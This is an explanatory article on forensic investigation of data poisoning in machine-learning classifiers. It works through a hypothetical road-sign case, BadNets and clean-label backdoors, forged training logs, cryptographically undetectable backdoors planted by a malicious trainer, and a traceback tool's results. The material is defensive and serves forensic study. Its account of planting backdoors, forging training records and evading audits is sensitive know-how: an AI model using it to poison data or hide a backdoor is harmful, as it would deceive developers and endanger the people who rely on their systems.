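# Tracing When and How Poisoned Samples Entered a Training Set

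## What an investigator has to find out

Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from examples. To build a program that reads road signs, a developer collects photographs of signs, labels each one "stop", "speed limit" and so on, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. The labelled photographs are the training data, and the trained program is a model. This model is a classifier because it sorts inputs into categories. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves.

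Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write the training of a classifier as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $\theta$ the parameters, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on that example. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples, and the finished parameters don't record how each example changed them. Checking every example before training is also impractical because modern datasets are so large, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

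### Poison, triggers and labels

Attackers poison training data for different purposes. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, attacks that make it get a few particular inputs wrong, and backdoor attacks. A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned examples that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern. Backdoor attacks are the hardest of the three to notice because the model performs well on ordinary inputs and passes its tests.

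In *BadNets*, the standard demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the stop signs in a dataset of 8,612 US traffic sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The model they trained on this data classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, a gap too small to raise suspicion. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

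Researchers score such attacks by the attack success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where $T(x)$ is the input with the trigger added and $y_{\text{target}}$ the label the attacker has picked. The condition on the right leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway.

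The poisoned signs in *BadNets* had false labels, so the attack is a dirty-label one. A person can see that something is wrong with such an image, and even crude filters help. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it over a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and inspected the images with the highest loss first. They found about 20 of the poisoned images among the top 300 or so. That is enough to alert an investigator, but about 80 poisoned images would still be in the set.

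In a clean-label attack every label is correct, which makes the attack harder to carry out. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on correctly labelled images of the target class, the attack failed, with only one class passing 50% attack success at a poisoning rate of 25%. The model could already recognise those images by their content, without relying on the trigger. So they made the images slightly harder to classify, either with small calculated distortions or by blending them towards another class with an image generator. The trigger then became the easiest cue to learn, while the labels still looked right to a human. Whether an attack is clean-label or dirty-label determines which checks are worth an investigator's time. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that comparing labels with contents can expose dirty-label poison, but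 that clean-label poison gets past simple checks of that kind.

### The path of the data

Between the world and a training set there are usually several hands. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, mention layers of data collectors, labellers and brokers. The route by which a particular sample reached the training set is its channel. For a road-sign classifier the path, with the places where poison can get in, looks like this:

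| Step | What happens | How poison can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Staff take photographs, download open datasets, copy images from the web, buy from vendors | A vendor sells altered images, or a stranger alters a public source |
| Labelling | Staff, contractors or software attach labels | A labeller attaches false labels |
| Assembly and storage | The developer merges batches, crops and resizes images, keeps them on servers | An insider or intruder edits the stored files |
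| Training | The developer fits a model, sometimes starting from one made elsewhere | An outside trainer plants a backdoor directly |
| Deployment | Cars read signs | No new training data; the attacker shows the trigger |
| Field data | Cars send back images and drivers' corrections | A user or a tampered car sends poison |
| Retraining | The developer adds new batches and trains again | New poison joins, and old poison stays in |

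The storage row is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that poisoned data was already poisoned when it arrived. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns about both third-party data and data that its owner fails to protect after taking it in. Shan and colleagues describe an attacker who breaches the server after the developer has screened the data but before training begins, and so avoids the screening entirely. In the training row, if an outside firm planted the backdoor while training the model, the developer can search its own dataset thoroughly and find no poisoned samples.

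Unlike everything above them in the table, field data come from the system's users, so an attacker needs no access to the developer's computers. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a possible attack on a chatbot that is retrained on user ratings. Attackers would coax undesirable answers out of the chatbot and give them a thumbs-up, and retraining on those ratings would gradually shift the model.

The two routes that are hardest to tell apart afterwards are development-time insertion and field-data contamination. In development-time insertion, the poison enters through data gathered or edited to build the system, before its use has supplied any data. In field-data contamination, it enters through data collected from the system's use and then used for retraining. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) draws a similar line between static poisoning, which happens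 before deployment, and live poisoning through feedback and continuously collected content. The two distinctions mostly agree, but they differ when a vendor delivers data after deployment, because the timing fits live poisoning but the data did not come from the system's use.

### A road-sign case

A hypothetical example helps compare methods and records. A developer trains a road-sign classifier on 500,000 images, some collected by its own staff and some bought, all obtained by January. Cars using the classifier then send back images from the road. The developer adds 40,000 of these images in April and 60,000 more in July, retraining the classifier each time. In August, a car misreads a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign, and other stickered signs cause the same error. In this example, 300 of the 600,000 images are poisoned, showing stop signs with yellow stickers but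 labeled as speed limits.

Three hundred in 600,000 is 0.05%. In slides on attacks against machine learning for NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev writes that poisoning as little as about 0.001% of the data can cause failures. His figure is for generative systems, so it makes the example's 0.05% plausible for a classifier but doesn't confirm it.

### Five questions

The investigation starts from a failure event, which is an observed bad output and the input that produced it. The developer then has to find out whether the failure was due to poisoning, which samples caused it, when and through which channel they entered the training set, and who put them there. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

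A misread sign can have causes other than poisoning. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which specially patterned stickers fooled a sign reader trained on clean data. That is evasion, an attack on the input at the moment of use. Models also make ordinary mistakes, and training data can go bad without an attacker. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) contrasts poisoning with model collapse, the decline of generative models that train on the output of other models. It attributes both to bad training data, but only poisoning to a strategic attacker. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists other possible causes, including a substituted model and gradual drift. It notes that the central difficulty for an investigator without access to the model itself is that different causes can look alike from outside.

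With full access, an investigator can test directly whether poison caused a misclassification. Shan and colleagues split the training samples into groups and make the model unlearn one group at a time. If poison was the cause, the misclassification will persist after the model unlearns some innocent group. An evasion attack or an ordinary error depends on fine details of the whole model, so unlearning any large group should change the result. The researchers tried the test on 100 samples for each of four evasion attacks and on 100 ordinary errors in each of their classification tasks, and it never wrongly blamed poisoning. They concede that a clever attacker could stage a false flag, an event built to make the investigation blame an innocent source, but they did not run the test against one.

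Finding the responsible samples is called traceback. Later sections describe how well it works in terms of precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned samples that are flagged. If a tool flags 320 images in the road-sign case and 290 of them are among the 300, its precision is about 91% and its recall about 97%. Someone supplied the 30 wrongly flagged images, and a false positive can turn into a false accusation, which is why Shan and colleagues ask for high precision. They also stress that an attack needs a critical mass of poisoned samples, and that the contribution of any one sample is small and hard to measure. If 200 of the 300 images would have been enough, there is no clear answer to which of them caused the August error.

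An investigator with a list of 300 file names can't tell how the files entered the training set unless someone recorded where each one came from. Shan and colleagues rely on logs or metadata for this step, and the NSA recommends a signed, append-only record of every change to the data. A later section covers lineage records like these, which trace a data item from its origin to a trained model.

Knowing which channel the poisoned samples came through does not show who was responsible. A vendor may have bought its images from a broker, or an intruder may have used an employee's password. Shan and colleagues want reliable records of where each item came from (its provenance) and a human check before anyone acts on a finding of blame. The developer may also be responsible. *FALC* (2026), a life-cycle model for AI forensics, includes deliberate neglect of due diligence, such as inadequate testing,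 among the wrongs an investigator may have to establish, along with anything an outsider did.

### The three times of a sample

A poisoned sample has at least three dates that an investigator needs to establish. Capture time is when someone created the sample, such as when they took a photograph. Ingestion time is when the sample entered the developer's store. Training time is when the developer first trained a model on it. These times can be months or years apart. A car might photograph a sign in May but have no connection to upload the picture until July, so the picture goes into the July model. An image the developer buys might be years old. A developer might also ingest a batch in January, set it aside, and first train on it in July.

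An investigator has to find out when a poisoned sample was captured, when the developer ingested it, and when a model was trained on it. The training date determines which models are affected. The ingestion date shows what the developer took in and when, which helps identify the channel the poison came through. The capture date helps narrow down who could have made the sample, but it is usually the least reliable of the three, because it is set outside the developer's control and an attacker can write any date into an image file. Some web datasets are lists of addresses, and the content at an address can change after the list's author checked it, so the poison may be newer than the date on the list.

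Edits make poisoning harder to date. If someone changes the label on a January image in June, the poisoning happened in June, but the file's capture and ingestion dates will both mislead. The cleanest convention is to count the altered sample as a new one with its own ingestion time. The NSA recommends storing each lasting change to a data item as a new entry, documenting the change, and digitally signing datasets at ingestion, which supports this convention.

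The misreading came to light in August, but that is neither when the poisoned samples entered the training set nor when the first infected model was trained. A backdoor has no visible effect until an input contains the trigger, so the first known failure can come long after the first infected model. The sooner an investigator separates the date of discovery from the question of entry, the better.

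### Four accounts of one failure

In the purchase account, all 300 images were in the set the developer had bought from a vendor by January. In the vehicle account, all 300 came with the cars' uploads in July. In the split account, 180 came in January and 120 in July. In the re-delivery account, the vendor sent a clean batch in January and resent it in July with the poison in it. The new files replaced the old ones, so the number of images never changed.

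| Account | Capture | Ingestion of the poison | First model trained on it | Suspect models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Before January | January | January | January, April, July |
| Vehicle | Probably between April and July | July | July | July |
| Split | Both periods | January for 180, July for 120 | January | January, April, July |
| Re-delivery | Before January, with stickers and false labels added later | July | July | July |

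The developer's next step depends on which row is true. Under the vehicle account, it can redeploy the April model while it cleans the July uploads. Under the purchase account, the April model was trained on the same 300 poisoned images, and cars have been exposed since January. Under the split account, an investigator who stops after finding 120 bad images in the July batch will restore an April model trained on the other 180. Under the re-delivery account, the January and April models are clean, even though the photographs themselves are old, and the investigator needs to find out who could have altered the vendor's files between the two deliveries.

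Deleting the poisoned samples from the dataset may also not be enough to remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored US sign reader and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% when the trigger was present, while a comparison model without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. They left the earlier layers unchanged, so the result does not apply to training from scratch. But a developer who updates an old model and keeps part of it has to know which earlier versions were trained on poisoned data. The NSA makes the same point about models that other people build on a compromised one.

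An investigator also has to find out who is responsible. The purchase account points to the vendor, and perhaps to the developer's own checks on what it buys. Blame is harder to place under the vehicle account. Anyone can put a yellow sticker on a real stop sign and wait for cars to photograph it, but the pictures would then carry the true label, and Turner and colleagues found that a trigger on ordinary, correctly labelled images hardly works. The false labels would also have had to come from a tampered car, drivers' corrections, or a labeller who handled the uploads after they arrived. The failure in August is consistent with each of these sources, and with the other three accounts.

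## What theory says a trained model can reveal about its data

The August misreading fits all four accounts, so an investigator will want more evidence. The obvious place to look is the model, because its parameters were computed from the training data and it may be possible to work backwards from them. Computer scientists have proved several results about how far this can go, but each holds only under certain conditions, some of which the road-sign classifier does not meet.

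### Different data, same model

Most developers train with stochastic gradient descent. At each step the procedure takes a small random group of examples, called a minibatch. For each example it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a change to the parameters would alter the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters against the average gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i, \theta_t)$$

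Here $b$ is the minibatch size and $\eta$ is the step size. The update depends only on the average gradient, so two different minibatches with the same average gradient produce the same parameters, and the later parameters can't be used to tell which minibatch was used.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, turned this observation into a definition. They were studying whether a company can prove that it has removed a person's data from a model. Suppose the developer keeps a log of the training run, with the minibatch used at each step and a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters, after it. A dataset $D'$ forges the real dataset $D$ if someone can keep every checkpoint and replace every minibatch with one from $D'$, so that

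$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - g(\theta_t, \tilde{B}_t) \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where $g$ is the update rule, $\tilde{B}_t$ the substitute minibatch and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance for rounding errors. The two datasets are forgeable if this works in both directions. A checker who reruns the forged log will find it in order, although nobody ever trained on $D'$. A developer could use such a log to deny having trained on someone's data, a possibility that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) takes up.

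The argument that substitutes exist is statistical. If the gradients of single examples have total variance $\sigma^2$ around a mean $\mu$, the average $\bar{g}$ over $b$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/b$, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$\Pr\left[\lVert \bar{g} - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\right] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Two large minibatches from the same population will therefore probably both be within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, and so within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Thudi and colleagues extend this from one step to whole runs and show that the probability of forging approaches 1 as the minibatches grow. The proof assumes that the two datasets are independent samples from the same population. To forge almost any dataset at any tolerance, the trainer must also be free to choose the minibatch size and keep drawing new data indefinitely.

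Real trainers have limited data, so they also tested forging in practice, on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They picked a training step that had used a particular image, drew random minibatches without that image, and kept the best one. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the error was around $10^{-6}$. When they drew from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, it stayed below $10^{-4}$. They conclude that blaming a model's failure on particular training samples is ill-defined when forging is possible, unless training is subject to extra constraints.

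### When forging fails

Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, argues that even an error of $10^{-6}$ matters, because training with a fixed random seed is deterministic and a checker has no reason to accept a step that differs from the log in even one bit. Baluta's experiments support this. Adding the same numbers in a different order produced differences of about $10^{-14}$, which grew over five passes through the data into visibly different models. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls a forgery with zero error exact and one with a small error approximate. Thudi and colleagues had demonstrated the approximate kind.

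For exact forgery Baluta gives a test that can rule it out at a given step. Write the gradients of all $m$ training samples at a checkpoint as the columns of a matrix $G$. A forger who swaps one minibatch for another of the same size needs a way to add some gradients and subtract others that comes to zero:

$$Gz = 0, \qquad z_i \in \{-1, 0, 1\}, \quad z \ne 0$$

Searching for such a $z$ directly appears to be intractable, so Baluta looks only at the last binary digit of each number. In fixed-point arithmetic, where numbers are whole multiples of some smallest unit, a number and its negative have the same last digit, and the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of its terms. So if some combination of gradients cancels, their last digits must add to an even number in every coordinate. Gaussian elimination modulo 2 on the matrix of last digits shows whether any combination does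 that. If none does, no forgery exists at that step.

The check took about 21 minutes per checkpoint on average for networks with millions of parameters. All 25 checkpoints Baluta tested from the digit classifier passed, as did 30 more from two networks trained on small photographs. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the conference paper behind this part of the thesis, reports that the earlier method would have judged the same checkpoints forgeable, and attributes the disagreement to details the definitions left unstated.

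Baluta's result is limited in several ways. The substitutes come from the same dataset and must match the original minibatch's size, whereas *zkUnlearner* allows any size. A failed check is inconclusive, and the check always fails if the samples outnumber the parameters. Most importantly for an investigator, the check applies only to single steps of one recorded run. Baluta acknowledges that a different run could end at the same final parameters.

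Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, take a position between the two. They think zero tolerance is unrealistic when the original hardware and software are gone, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding and gives slightly different results. They measured the size of these differences for several kinds of network and compared them with the errors of existing forgeries, which were often several orders of magnitude larger. A checker who sets the tolerance at the level of normal noise would catch those forgeries. Better forgeries may exist in theory, since infinitely many minibatches of arbitrary numbers may give the same gradient, but it is hard to find one made of valid images, with pixel values between 0 and 255 and proper labels. They conjecture that this may be computationally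 infeasible even for very simple models.

It isn't clear that anyone could forge a training log that omits the poisoned road-sign images and still produces the backdoored model. Thudi and colleagues forged logs that omitted ordinary digits, and their proof assumes that both datasets come from the same population. Poisoned images work because their gradients push the parameters in directions that clean images don't. If the developer trains in minibatches of 1,000, about 39% of the minibatches contain at least one of the 300 poisoned images, and a forger would need to replace each of those with a clean minibatch that produces nearly the same update.

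Even if another dataset could have produced the same model, reliable records can show an investigator which data the developer used. Forgeability matters when the only evidence is the finished model, or when the log comes from someone with a reason to falsify it.

### Backdoors without poisoned samples

A model can have a backdoor even though every sample in its training set is clean. Thudi and colleagues built on an earlier attack in which the adversary controlled only the order of the training examples. Carefully selecting the examples for each step was enough to teach a model behaviour that appeared nowhere in the data. The attacker must control the training run.

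Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove much more about such an adversary, assuming that the trainer is malicious. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm returns an accurate classifier, then secretly sells customers a way to get their loans approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount. They define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. One produces the classifier and a secret key, and the other uses the key to change any input slightly so that it gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

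One backdoor construction works on any classifier, even without its training data. The trainer adds a small component that reads part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and changes the output whenever the signature is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. This requires only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptography assumes that these "one-way functions" exist. But the guarantee holds only against people who can only query the model, since someone who reads its parameters might notice the extra component.

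In the other construction, even an auditor who has all the parameters and the entire training set can't efficiently detect the backdoor. It applies to a network whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers, so training adjusts only the output layer. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a rigged distribution. Telling the rigged numbers from honest ones is as hard as certain lattice problems on which newer encryption schemes rely. Even a proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would not rule out a backdoor unless it also covered the randomness.

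Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems are more limited than their summary, which says that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. The proofs that give the detector full access to the model cover only networks with one hidden layer, and they leave open whether such backdoors would survive the further gradient descent that normally follows random initialisation. The researchers also doubt that data poisoning could achieve the same secrecy, because existing statistical defences suggest that it leaves detectable traces. A vendor who adds altered images to a dataset has far less power than the trainer in these proofs.

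Unlike the auditor, an investigator also starts with a failure event. In the rigged-randomness construction, activating the backdoor means adding the same key to every input, so anyone who has a backdoored input and its clean original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The signature construction does not have this weakness, since seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. None of the four road-sign accounts involves an outside trainer, but if a developer did hire one, finding a clean dataset would not be enough to clear the firm.

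### Why poison has to be judged in groups

To find poisoned samples in a training set, an investigator can use training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular samples contributed to a particular output. The best-known tool, the influence function, estimates how removing a given sample would change the model, without retraining it. It uses a first-order approximation, which treats the effect as proportional to the size of the change and is accurate only for small changes.

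Single-sample scores are poorly suited to finding poison. If 200 of the 300 poisoned road-sign images would be enough for the backdoor, removing any one of the 300 leaves it working. The true effect of removing each poisoned image is then zero, the same as for a harmless photograph of a stop sign, so even a perfectly accurate score would miss all 300. Real attacks probably don't have such a sharp threshold, but the same thing happens whenever there is more poison than the attack needs.

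Shan and colleagues tested influence functions on a *BadNets* attack against a classifier of small photographs and got less than 69% precision and recall. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect.

Testing every group of 300 images from a set of 600,000 is infeasible because there are roughly $10^{1119}$ such groups. Shan and colleagues therefore cluster the data and discard innocent clusters.

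Estimating the effect of a whole group of training samples is more promising. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared the predicted and actual effects of removing many kinds of groups from real datasets. The two correlated surprisingly well, even where the predicted size of the effect was far off. The paper's analysis shows that this correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general. The study was not designed to examine poisoning, so an investigator can at most hope that the predictions rank suspect groups correctly.

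Koh and colleagues mention dividing credit between data sources as one use for group estimates. With poison, even exact measurements of a batch's effect can mislead. Under the split account, 180 poisoned images came in January and 120 in July. If the backdoor needs 200, removing either batch disables it, so each seems fully responsible. If it needs only 100, removing either batch leaves it working, so neither seems responsible. An investigator has to remove the batches separately and together before drawing any conclusion about them.

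### From flagged images to a channel

A trained model can reveal a poisoned sample's channel only indirectly. Training uses the images and labels but not the vendor's name or the ingestion date, so the model would be identical if the same file had come from a car instead of a vendor and the training order had been the same. The channel can leave a trace if, for instance, images from cars are blurrier than bought ones, or if the developer trained on the January data before the July data. Otherwise the investigator needs records to identify the channel.

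Suppose the developer has those records and the vehicle account is true, so all 300 poisoned images came in July. A tracer finds all 300 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of clean images. These false flags include 500 images from the January batch, 40 from April and about 60 from July. January then accounts for 56% of the roughly 900 flagged images, so an investigator who simply counts flags will wrongly blame the vendor.

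The mistake is a base-rate error. January supplied so many images that even a tiny error rate produces more flags than the real poison does. Dividing by the size of each batch corrects it: the tracer flagged 0.1% of the January images, 0.1% of the April images and 0.6% of the July images, which points to July. For a channel $c$ with $N_c$ images, $P_c$ of them poisoned, the expected number of flags is

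$$F_c = r P_c + f\,(N_c - P_c)$$

where $r$ is the tracer's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. Dividing by $N_c$ gives

$$\frac{F_c}{N_c} = f + (r - f)\,\frac{P_c}{N_c}$$

So as long as $r$ is larger than $f$, and both are the same for every channel, the channel with the highest flag rate has the highest share of poison. To rank the channels this way, an investigator needs only the flags and the size of each channel. To estimate how many poisoned images a channel contained, the investigator also needs values for $r$ and $f$:

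$$P_c = \frac{F_c - f N_c}{r - f}$$

For July this gives $(360 - 60)/0.999$, or about 300.

In the road-sign case, a person could also look through the 900 flagged images and pick out the ones with yellow stickers. The calculation matters more for clean-label poison, which a person may not be able to identify by looking. A much better tracer would avoid most of the problem, but for 98% of its flags to be correct here, with full recall, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%.

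The assumption of equal error rates is the weak point. Suppose the purchase account is true and all the poison came in January, but in July the cars got a new camera, and the tracer wrongly flags 0.6% of its pictures.

| Batch | Images | Poison in July, equal error rates | Poison in January, more errors in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 500,000 | 500 flagged (0.10%) | 800 flagged (0.16%) |
| April | 40,000 | 40 flagged (0.10%) | 40 flagged (0.10%) |
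| July | 60,000 | 360 flagged (0.60%) | 360 flagged (0.60%) |

The July row is the same in both cases. In the right-hand column, the flag rates point to July, while the raw counts happen to point to the correct batch. The investigator can guard against this by measuring the tracer's error rate separately on clean images from each channel, but measuring low rates takes many images. With 25,000 known clean images from a batch, the standard error on a rate of 0.1% is about 0.02 percentage points.

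That is too coarse for the split account, in which the 180 poisoned images in January raise that batch's flag rate only from 0.1% to about 0.136%. This increase is less than two standard errors, while July stands out at 0.3%, so an investigator could easily clear January by mistake.

Flag rates also can't distinguish the purchase account from the re-delivery account, in which the vendor's July files replaced clean January ones. If the developer groups images by their original batch, both accounts give flag rates of 0.16%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The accounts differ only in when the files changed, so the investigator needs a record of the July overwrite to tell them apart.

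## Experiments that trace a failure to training samples in classifiers

Comparing flag rates between batches only helps if a tool can find poisoned samples. Shan and colleagues built one, which they believe was the first of its kind. Given the trained model, the whole training set and one failure event, it returns a list of suspect training samples. The tool starts by treating every training sample as a suspect, then discards large groups of clean samples until only the poisoned ones are left.

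### Discarding the innocent samples

The tool first estimates how the model's parameters would have to change for the model to forget each sample. To do this, Shan and colleagues add an artificial label, NULL, which stands for "no knowledge learned" and assigns equal probability to every class. They then compute the gradient of the loss against that label:

$$v(x) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(F(x), \text{NULL})$$

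Here $F$ is the trained model, $\ell$ its loss on one sample, and $\theta$ the parameters of its final layer only. For a standard classifier this works out to

$$v(x) = (p - u)\,h^{\top}$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the image, $p$ the probabilities the model predicts, and $u$ the equal probabilities of the NULL label. Two images therefore get similar values of $v$ when the model computes similar features for them and predicts similar classes. The label in the training set does not enter the formula. Poisoned samples taught the model something that clean samples did not, so their values of $v$ should lie apart from the rest.

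A standard clustering method, k-means, then splits the samples into two groups by their values of $v$. To decide whether a group is innocent, the tool makes the model unlearn it and feeds the failure event to the altered model. If $x_a$ is the misread input and $y_a$ the wrong label, the group counts as innocent when

$$\ell(F^-(x_a), y_a) \le \ell(F(x_a), y_a)$$

where $F^-$ is the model after unlearning. The loss here measures disagreement with the wrong label, so a low value means the model is confident in its mistake. Unlearning clean samples leaves that confidence intact or strengthens it, while unlearning the poison destroys it. In a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the average loss was 0.09 for the original model. It fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned an innocent group and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned the poisoned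 one. In probabilities, the model's belief in the wrong label was roughly 91%, 98% and 0.1%.

Retraining from scratch for every test would take too long. Instead, the tool continues training the original model, with the suspect group $D_1$ relabelled as NULL and the remaining data unchanged:

$$\min_{\theta} \left( \sum_{x \in D_1} \ell(F(x), \text{NULL}) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D \setminus D_1} \ell(F(x), y) \right)$$

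After discarding an innocent group, the tool splits the remaining samples again and repeats the test. It stops when it can't find another group to discard, and flags the rest. Tracing the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10 took about three rounds on average. Tracing a clean-label attack on the same photographs took almost 11, because its poisoned images lie much closer to the clean ones.

Shan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the test. Let $\alpha$ be the share of clean data in the full training set, $\alpha^-$ the share after removing a group, and $L_p$ the average loss on the attacker's inputs. If training always finds the best possible model for its data, then

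$$(\alpha - \alpha^-)\left(L_p(F) - L_p(F^-)\right) \ge 0$$

So if removing a group lowers the loss on the attacker's inputs, the share of clean samples in the remaining data can't have increased. A second version of the theorem covers gradient descent, but only for convex losses, and neural network losses aren't convex.

The theorem shows that a discarded group was less poisoned than the rest, but not that it was clean. Suppose one group in the road-sign data held 300,000 images, including 30 of the 300 poisoned ones. Removing it would raise the poisoned share of the remainder from 0.05% to 0.09%. The model could well become more confident in its mistake, and the tool would then discard the 30 poisoned images. The method therefore depends on the clustering to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Shan and colleagues reported that the discarded groups contained only clean data in practice.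 But the tool flags everything it doesn't discard, so the few poisoned samples it missed must have been in discarded groups.

### Accuracy on nine tasks

Shan and colleagues tested the tool on nine tasks, which combined four image datasets and one dataset of computer programs with three dirty-label and three clean-label attacks. For each task, they traced 1,000 failure events and averaged the results.

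| Attack | Training set | Poisoned share | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| *BadNets* | ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan (optimised trigger) | VGGFace, 2.6 million faces | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical trigger (eyeglasses) | 762 photographs of faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
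| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | 600,000 programs | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The first four rows list dirty-label attacks. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew are clean-label attacks without a trigger. They make small changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one specific unaltered image. The malware attack marks harmful programs so that the model classifies them as harmless. All run times are for a single GPU. Splitting the work between five machines cut the longest from 209 minutes to about 50.

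In the dirty-label tests, a tenth of the training data was poisoned, 200 times the 0.05% in the road-sign case. On ImageNet, the tool's precision was 99.1%, so it wrongly flagged roughly 1,150 clean images, about one in a thousand. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 600 images in the road-sign investigation, as in the base-rate example. But in the Bullseye Polytope test on ImageNet, with about 128 poisoned images, it wrongly flagged only about one clean image on average. Its errors therefore seem to depend more on the amount of poison than on the size of the dataset, which would help the road-sign developer. The comparison is imperfect because in the polytope tests the developer builds on a model already trained on clean data, and the attack targets a single image. None of the nine tasks is a dirty-label backdoor with as little poison as the road-sign case.

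The tool missed 2.9% of the poisoned photographs in the eyeglasses attack. To see whether these mattered, the researchers removed them and retrained the model. The attack success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs, so the missed photographs had barely contributed to the backdoor. Someone repairing the model can ignore such photographs, but they still matter when tracing the source of the poison. If two vendors had supplied poisoned photographs and one vendor's had little effect on the model, the tool might list only the other vendor's files.

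Shan and colleagues also compared their tool with four existing defences, which they adapted to search for poison after an attack. Two of them worked well on simple backdoors. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual patterns in the model's features, reached 95.3% precision and 92.4% recall against *BadNets* on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, reached 98.7% and 96.6%. But Neural Cleanse found no trigger in the eyeglasses and malware attacks, and Spectral Signatures had only 2.1% precision on the malware attack. On the clean-label image attacks, the other two defences had precision between about 35% and 58%. The comparison somewhat favours the new tool, because these defences were not designed to use a failure event, the extra evidence an investigator has.

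The researchers then attacked their own tool, assuming an attacker who fully understood how it worked and could read all the training data. Most of these attacks weakened the poison faster than they weakened the traceback. The largest drop in precision that the paper reports in detail was from 99.8% to 94.1%, and by then the attack success rate had fallen to 21%. Precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92% even when up to half of the dataset was poisoned. These results are for classifiers of images and programs. In a 2026 comparison covered in the next section, the tool did poorly on models that write code.

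The tool works only with the exact data on which the developer trained the failing model. Suppose the re-delivery account is true and the developer has only the vendor's clean January files, because nobody kept the July ones. Running the tool on the July model with the January files can't identify the poisoned images, because those files don't contain them.

### Failures without poison and false flags

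The test described earlier for failures that poison did not cause is the tool's first round. If the tool finds no group to discard in that round, it rules out poisoning. However, it would also find nothing to discard if poison ended up in both groups, so a poisoned failure could be mistaken for an ordinary one. The researchers recognise that an attacker might aim for this.

The test also can't show whether the wrong labels were an attack or an accident. If a contractor had labelled 300 stickered stop signs as speed limits by mistake, the model would have learned the same wrong rule, and the tool would presumably have found the images in the same way. Intent would have to be established from records and the people involved.

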